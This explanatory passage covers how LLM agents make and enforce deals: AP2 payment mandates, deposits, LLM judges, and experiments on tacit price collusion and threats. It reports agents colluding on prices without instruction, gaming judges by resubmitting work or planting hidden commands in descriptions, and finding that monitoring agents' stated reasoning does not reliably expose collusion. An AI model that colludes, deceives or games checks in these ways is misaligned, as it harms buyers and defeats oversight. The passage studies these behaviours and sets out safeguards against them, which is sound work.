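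Agents running on Kimi-K2, an open model, wrote programs to play games for them. In each of ten stages, an agent could study its opponent's last program and write a new one, and the programs could also read each other during play. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, cooperative agents were told to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and deceptive agents were told to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation where successful types became more common, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complex game about collecting coins, the agents told only to maximise their payoff took over.

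These results don't show that disclosure caused the cooperation, because the main experiments had no comparison with hidden code. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, when agents relied on how earlier stages had gone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple strategies that reward cooperation and punish defection, which can work in any repeated game.

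What LLM agents disclose also matters. A prompt doesn't determine what a model will do, and no one can tell from a model's weights whether it will keep a promise. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of each other's policies, but an approximate interpretation can be wrong in exactly the cases that matter. Having the model write a short program before the deal, and letting that program make the decision, is safer. The other side then needs proof that this program is running and that the principal can't replace it, which again requires a trusted host.

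### Signed payment mandates

Payment systems for agents use signatures to bind the principal. Google's AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires a shopping agent to have two signed documents to make a purchase. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy these goods, and a payment mandate shows those handling the payment that the agent may pay for them. According to *AP2 Mandates*, a guide for the related shopping protocol UCP, the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds.

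If the user is present, they see the final purchase and sign it. If not, they sign limits in advance. Suppose a user wants running shoes for at most $120:

1. A screen that no language model controls shows the user the limits, and the user signs them. The signed document also names the agent's own signing key.
2. The agent picks a pair for $110, and the merchant sends a signed checkout with the goods and the price.
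3. The agent signs both mandates. Each contains a hash of the checkout, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content.
4. The merchant and the company that holds the user's payment details check the mandates against the user's limits.

AP2 requires ordinary code, not a language model, to make these checks, so a seller that talks the agent into paying $150 still doesn't get the money. The approval also can't be moved to another purchase, because a payment mandate fails verification if it is attached to a different checkout (*Beyond the Mandate*, 2026).

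An agent might use the same signed limits to buy two pairs from two merchants. AP2 forbids the agent to present the limits again unless it has received a rejection, but this rule is weaker than the rest because it relies on the agent, which the specification itself treats as a potential attacker. A designer should make sure that the company holding the payment details also refuses a second payment, which requires a record that spans several merchants. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) studies relations across whole transactions in AP2, x402, MPP and ACP.

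An AP2 mandate proves that the user authorised a payment, but not that the goods arrived. Mandates and their signed receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but AP2 leaves others to decide how to resolve it. AP2 also doesn't yet cover an agent that delegates its authority to another agent.

### Legal liability

The law can penalise a breach that software neither prevented nor covered with a deposit. Ciliberto and colleagues, citing the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), write that the law doesn't generally treat an agent as a legal person liable for a breach, though the people or companies behind it may remain liable. UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting attributes what an automated system does to the person who uses it for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The Model Law is a template with legal force only in countries that adopt it.

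Liability can be enough to enforce commitments even though it affects the principal, not the model. A principal that has to pay damages has reason to instruct its agent to honour contracts, even if that lowers the agent's payoff. A deposit has the same effect if the money belongs to the principal.

The threat of a lawsuit is weak for small deals. If a breach costs the victim $40 and a lawsuit costs $200, the victim probably won't sue, and the breaching agent's principal knows it. The victim must also identify that principal and collect from it, possibly in another country. A signed mandate helps with one part of a case because it shows whether the agent stayed within its principal's limits.

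### Checking that the agent did the work

Escrow, deposits and damages all require someone to establish whether the agent kept its promise. Software can do this when the promise concerns something it can observe directly, such as whether a payment arrived or a program passes agreed tests. Even then, the parties have to define the promise precisely. For example, a hotel's confirmation proves that the hotel accepted the booking, but not that the room is still available, so a contract with a booking agent has to state whether the agent earns its fee by obtaining the confirmation or by securing an available room.

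Checking every job may cost too much. If someone checks one job in five and each check catches 80 per cent of bad jobs, the overall chance of detection is 16 per cent. Offsetting a gain of 40 from cheating then takes a deposit of 250, compared with 50 when every job is checked. A designer can therefore spend less on checks if principals can afford larger deposits.

Checkers also make mistakes in the other direction. Suppose they wrongly find a breach in a share f of honest work. Honest agents then lose fD on average, so the deposit has to satisfy

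D ≥ g / (q − f).

With g = 40, q = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the deposit rises from 50 to about 57. An honest agent then loses about 5.7 credits per job on average, so it has reason to raise its price to recover them. If the checker rejects good work as often as bad, no deposit is large enough.

Much of the work people give language models, such as a report or a design, has no simple test, so the obvious judge is another language model. The judge model in Wyse and colleagues' board game made few mistakes, but it only had to decide whether an agreement covered a given square, which is much easier than judging quality.

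A judge that assesses quality has to read material from the party that wants a good verdict. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that a hotel could write its description to please the expert without improving the hotel. The description could also contain hidden commands, as some descriptions did in Bansal and colleagues' market. A judge that sees only the evidence both sides agreed on, in a fixed format, is harder to attack but may miss relevant information.

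Agents can also get bad work accepted by submitting it repeatedly. If a judge wrongly accepts bad work 10 per cent of the time, and each attempt is independent, an agent that can try ten times has a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting it accepted. The travel contract records the first rating, so an agent gains nothing by submitting the same evidence again. But it could add one photo and call it new evidence. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend limiting repeated attempts and specifying when new evidence allows another assessment.

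Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each independently accept bad work 10 per cent of the time, a majority will accept it 2.8 per cent of the time. If the judges are copies of one model and always err together, the rate stays at 10 per cent. A judge that runs on the same model as the worker may also miss the same errors the worker misses.

The parties should test the judge before they sign, using borderline cases and deliberate attempts to deceive it. They can use the results to estimate q and f when setting the deposit. For larger deals, they can let either side appeal to a human arbiter, with the loser paying the fee. If the fee is 30 credits and the customer expects to win nine times in ten, an appeal costs it 3 credits on average, so appealing is worthwhile when more than about 3.3 credits are at stake.

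## Collusion, threats and unequal deals

Contracts, deposits and repeated dealings help agents cooperate, but their cooperation may harm others. In the earlier auction of two GPUs, A values the pair at 12 credits, B values one at 7 and C values one at 4, so A wins both if everyone bids honestly. If B and C agree to bid 13 each, they win both GPUs and pay nothing, just as B did when it bid through two agents. The GPUs go to agents that value them at a combined 11 instead of 12, and the seller's revenue falls from 11 to 0.

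VCG is strategyproof, but this only means that no agent gains by lying alone. If only B bids 13, it pays 8 for a GPU worth 7 to it. But if C bids 13, B gets its GPU for free whether it bids 7 or 13, so B gains nothing by backing out. The same holds for C if B bids 13. The two agents therefore need only a message before the auction to collude, without a contract or a threat of punishment.

A minimum price can remove the gain from the scheme. At 5.5 credits per GPU, B would gain 1.5 and C would lose 1.5, which leaves them nothing to share. A would still pay 11 if everyone were honest. But the seller has to guess the right minimum, and if C is the only bidder, both GPUs stay idle.

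### High prices without messages

Sellers that keep prices high have a harder task than B and C, because each can gain by undercutting the others. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether LLM agents would keep prices high anyway. Two GPT-4 agents sold competing products for 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The agents could not exchange messages, and their prompt told them to maximise long-run profit but did not mention cooperation. The competitive price, at which neither seller could gain by changing its own price for one round, was 1.47. A monopolist owning both firms would have charged 1.92.

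Fish and colleagues compared two prompts. One included an instruction not to take actions that "undermine profitability", and the other included a statement that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Average prices exceeded the competitive level with both prompts, but the first led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. Agents with the first prompt said in all 20 trials that undercutting would sell more, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers repeated the first condition with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, so the problem persists in a model newer than GPT-4.

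In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers themselves, using the open model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed patient agents to maximise profit over a long period and short-sighted agents to maximise it over a short one.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level (%) |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | about 0 |
| Two patient | 22 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10 |
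| Two with unequal access to past prices | 7 |
| Two patient, with models of different sizes | 21 |
| Three patient | 36 |
| Four patient | 11 |
| Five patient | 3 |

More sellers eventually brought prices down here, but that effect depends on the model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested markets of four sellers, using each developer's cheapest model with little or no reasoning. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents captured 79 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agents 72 per cent, and DeepSeek agents only 24 per cent. Mixing models from different developers did not reliably reduce collusion.

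All these markets were simple simulations. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) notes that studies of this kind often involve only two agents and a fixed protocol. The simulations show that LLM agents can keep prices high without being told to, but not how often this happens in real markets.

### Collusion or independent high pricing

High prices alone do not establish collusion. In Lee's experiment, prices in markets of GPT-5 Nano agents drifted above the monopoly level and never settled. Buyers paid more, but the sellers earned no extra profit because too many customers left. This looks more like bad pricing than successful collusion.

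Keppo and colleagues therefore infer collusion only when prices settle above the competitive level. They also checked that their agents could find the best price for a monopolist and the competitive price in a single round, because an agent that can't find the competitive price may charge too much by mistake. Short-sighted agents priced competitively and patient ones did not, so incompetence is unlikely to explain the patient agents' high prices.

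How sellers respond to a price cut provides further evidence about collusion. In Lee's market, if all four sellers charge the monopoly price, each earns 0.20 per round. A seller that cuts its price from 2.05 to 1.50 earns 0.34, while its rivals each earn 0.08. If the rivals respond by charging the competitive price, everyone earns about 0.08. The seller that cut its price then gains 0.14 once but loses 0.12 in each round of punishment, so two rounds of punishment make the cut unprofitable. If the rivals never respond, a seller that keeps its price high is giving up profit. An investigator who can rerun the market should force one agent to cut its price and observe the others.

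Fish and colleagues found some signs of reward and punishment. Under the first prompt, when a rival's previous price was 0.10 higher, an agent's next price was about 0.01 higher, after allowing for the agent's own previous price. But agents that merely copied each other would show a similar pattern. The researchers also reset old runs and replaced an agent's notes with either a plan to avoid a price war, which raised its next price by 0.039 on average, or a plan to undercut, which lowered it by 0.038. Both changes erased the agent's other notes, so the erasure can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. This is good evidence that concern about price wars helped keep prices up.

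Punishment seems to have been weaker in Lee's mixed markets. Gemini agents tended to set a high price that the others stayed slightly below, and once the market had settled, they responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. Lee interprets this as price leadership, in which one seller's high price guides the rest.

The standard of proof for collusion should depend on how the finding will be used. Lee notes that antitrust law generally requires an agreement, which prices alone may not establish. A platform that wants to protect buyers can act on persistently high prices without proving intent, provided it has ruled out higher costs as the cause.

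### Warnings, penalties and competitors

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues simulated markets in which two firms each decided how much of two products to make. The firms could collude by each taking one product and leaving the other to the rival. In 90 runs per condition, the researchers classed collusion as severe in 50 per cent of runs without any rules, 44.4 per cent with a written ban in the prompt, and 5.6 per cent with enforced penalties.

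With the penalties in place, software checked public data for signs of market division. It could warn a firm, fine it 35 to 100 per cent of its profit for the round, or suspend it. Both firms saw their current status in the prompt, and a log that nobody could alter recorded every penalty. The software issued 427 fines and took action in 81 of the 90 runs.

The improvement may be smaller for buyers than the drop to 5.6 per cent suggests. Two of the software's four warning signs, concentration and specialisation, also determined the collusion score, so firms could improve their scores by avoiding those two signs. Total profit fell by only 16 per cent, and fines may account for some of that fall. A better test would also measure what buyers pay and assess collusion with measures that do not affect the penalties.

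*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared several remedies in Fish and colleagues' market, using DeepSeek-V3.1. The table gives results for the prompt that led to higher prices. The score is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

| Remedy | Score | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt that someone monitors the market | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
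| Deduction from profit for persistent overpricing | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller with random prices near the competitive level | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The agents saw their reduced profits but not the formula for the deduction. The ranking is tentative because each condition had only seven runs. The third seller disrupted collusion, but it also took customers from the other two. A platform can't always add a seller, and Garra points out that prices below the competitive level are not necessarily the right goal.

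Warnings against collusion may work in some markets and fail in others. GPT-5 Mini responded to an instruction to avoid collusion in Keppo and colleagues' experiment. But in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' markets, its average collusion score rose from 2.93 to 3.60, on a scale from 0 to 4, when the prompt banned collusion. Designers should therefore test a warning in the market where it will apply and have penalties ready in case it fails.

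### Commitment to a threat

A deposit can make a threat credible as easily as it can make a promise credible. Suppose agent A holds a lock on a server that agent B needs, and demands 6 credits to release it. Keeping the lock for another day would cost A 3 credits and B 10. If B refuses to pay, A does better by releasing the lock, so B can ignore the demand. Now suppose A first deposits 5 credits that it forfeits if it releases the lock without payment. If B refuses, A would lose 3 credits by keeping the lock and 5 by releasing it, so A would keep it. B therefore does better to pay 6 credits than to lose 10.

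B could protect itself by committing never to pay. If A sees this in time, it has no reason to make the threat. If both commit without seeing what the other has done, A loses 3 and B loses 10.

Two agents can also lose by committing to hard demands, even when neither wants to do harm. In the example from the section on bargaining, agents share 100 units of computing time. Their outside options are 20 and 40, and negotiation gives them 40 and 60. Suppose each can commit in advance to reject any deal that gives its partner more than 1 unit above the partner's outside option. Agent 1's payoff comes first.

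| | Agent 2 negotiates | Agent 2 commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 negotiates** | 40, 60 | 21, 79 |
| **Agent 1 commits** | 59, 41 | 20, 40 |

If only one agent commits, the other does best to give in. If both commit, their demands add up to 138 units and there is no deal. When neither can see the other's choice, there is an equilibrium in which each commits with 95 per cent probability, so negotiations fail 90 per cent of the time. The failure rate is so high because giving in to a hard demand earns only 1 unit more than no deal. If each agent could commit to demanding only 10 units more than its negotiated share, negotiations would fail 25 per cent of the time in the corresponding equilibrium.

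A designer could publish each commitment immediately, so that the second agent knows to give in, but this rewards the faster agent. The designer could instead cancel both commitments if they conflict and let the agents negotiate. Both agents would then commit as a precaution, and they would end up with 40 and 60 again. Cancelling works only if the platform controls the commitments, because an agent bound by an outside contract could still refuse to move.

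Banning one-sided commitments would stop A's deposit, but it would also prevent useful commitments. For example, a price cap enforced by software commits a buyer to reject higher prices, which protects it from overspending. A narrower rule would ban commitments to damage someone who refuses a deal, while still letting agents walk away. Someone would still have to judge what counts as damage, because a supplier that stops deliveries may be exercising a right or making a threat.

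### Agents of unequal strength

An agent can get a worse deal without anyone threatening or deceiving it. Anthropic ran four parallel versions of its employee marketplace. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two, each participant had a 50 per cent chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that stronger models negotiated better deals and that the people who lost out didn't notice. If that holds more widely, principals can't be expected to correct the problem by switching agents, because they won't know they are getting worse deals.

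An agent's pricing habits can affect its earnings as much as its ability does. When Fish and colleagues paired agents given two different prompts, the agent whose prompt mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini agents earned less than Claude and DeepSeek agents because they kept prices high while the others undercut them slightly. A principal whose agent makes collusion possible by keeping prices high may therefore get the smallest share of the gains.

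Outside options create inequality even between equally capable agents. If agent 2 in the bargaining example improves its outside option from 40 to 60, its share under the Nash solution rises from 60 to 70 units. Agent 1's share falls from 40 to 30, although its own outside option has not changed.

Designers have good reason to reduce inequality that comes from bargaining skill. A principal with a weak agent may be no less deserving, and time spent outwitting another agent produces nothing. Rules against lying don't solve this, because a stronger model can still win by making better offers. Designers can choose mechanisms in which skill matters less, such as an ascending auction, where a bidder can clearly see that it is safe to stay in until the price reaches the item's value to that bidder. Giving both sides the same model also helps, but one principal may still write better instructions.

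Correcting for outside options is harder to justify. These options are often private, so agents would misreport them to qualify for help, and a principal with good alternatives can leave. Designers should usually only try to prevent deception and error here, for example by checking that a deal is no worse than the principal's outside option. Intervention is easier to justify when one side controls the other's alternatives, as when a platform sells computing time and can also block access to competing sellers.

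### Safeguards and their costs

A platform can restrict who may contract about what. For example, it might let a seller and a buyer agree on a price but refuse to enforce price agreements between competing sellers. Sellers then can't use the platform to enforce a cartel, but Fish and colleagues' agents kept prices high without any agreement. The rule can also block useful cooperation, such as a joint bid by two small firms for computing time they will share.

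Logs that an auditor can read make it easier to detect collusion and settle disputes. They also expose trade secrets, and may make collusion easier if competitors can read them. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, prices were lower when one seller had less data on past prices. The full log should therefore go only to the auditor. The auditor should not rely on agents' explanations, since Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, conclude from tests of nine models that monitoring stated reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard.

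Separate, sealed channels for bids prevent agents from arranging false bids on the platform, but B and C could still arrange them elsewhere, through their principals if necessary. Bidders may also be able to keep bids low without communicating. Fish and colleagues ran repeated first-price auctions in which two GPT-4 agents valued the item equally and could not communicate. When the prompt emphasised that lower bids mean higher profits, each agent earned on average 11.5 per cent of the item's value per round, compared with 0.6 per cent when it emphasised that higher bids win more often. Separating channels also prevents honest agents from explaining what they need, so it suits standard goods better than complicated projects.

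A fairness floor guarantees each side a minimum share of the gains. If a deal creates 40 units of gain and the floor is 30 per cent, neither agent can get less than 12. But enforcing the floor requires knowing the gain, and an agent can make its own share look smaller than it is by exaggerating its outside option. A minimum price protects the seller and is easier to enforce, but it can prevent worthwhile trades. If a seller's cost is 3 credits and a buyer's value is 5, a minimum price of 6 blocks a trade that could benefit both.

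A right to exit or renegotiate helps an agent that has signed a bad contract, and it can weaken a cartel if any member may leave without penalty. But it also brings back the hold-up problem. In the earlier dataset example, A could cancel the agreed price of 8 after B had spent its 6 credits, and demand a lower one. A designer can allow free exit until one side starts spending money, and afterwards require the agent that leaves to cover the other's verified costs. A would then have to pay B 6 credits to cancel. B would lose its expected profit of 2 but would no longer risk a loss by starting the work.
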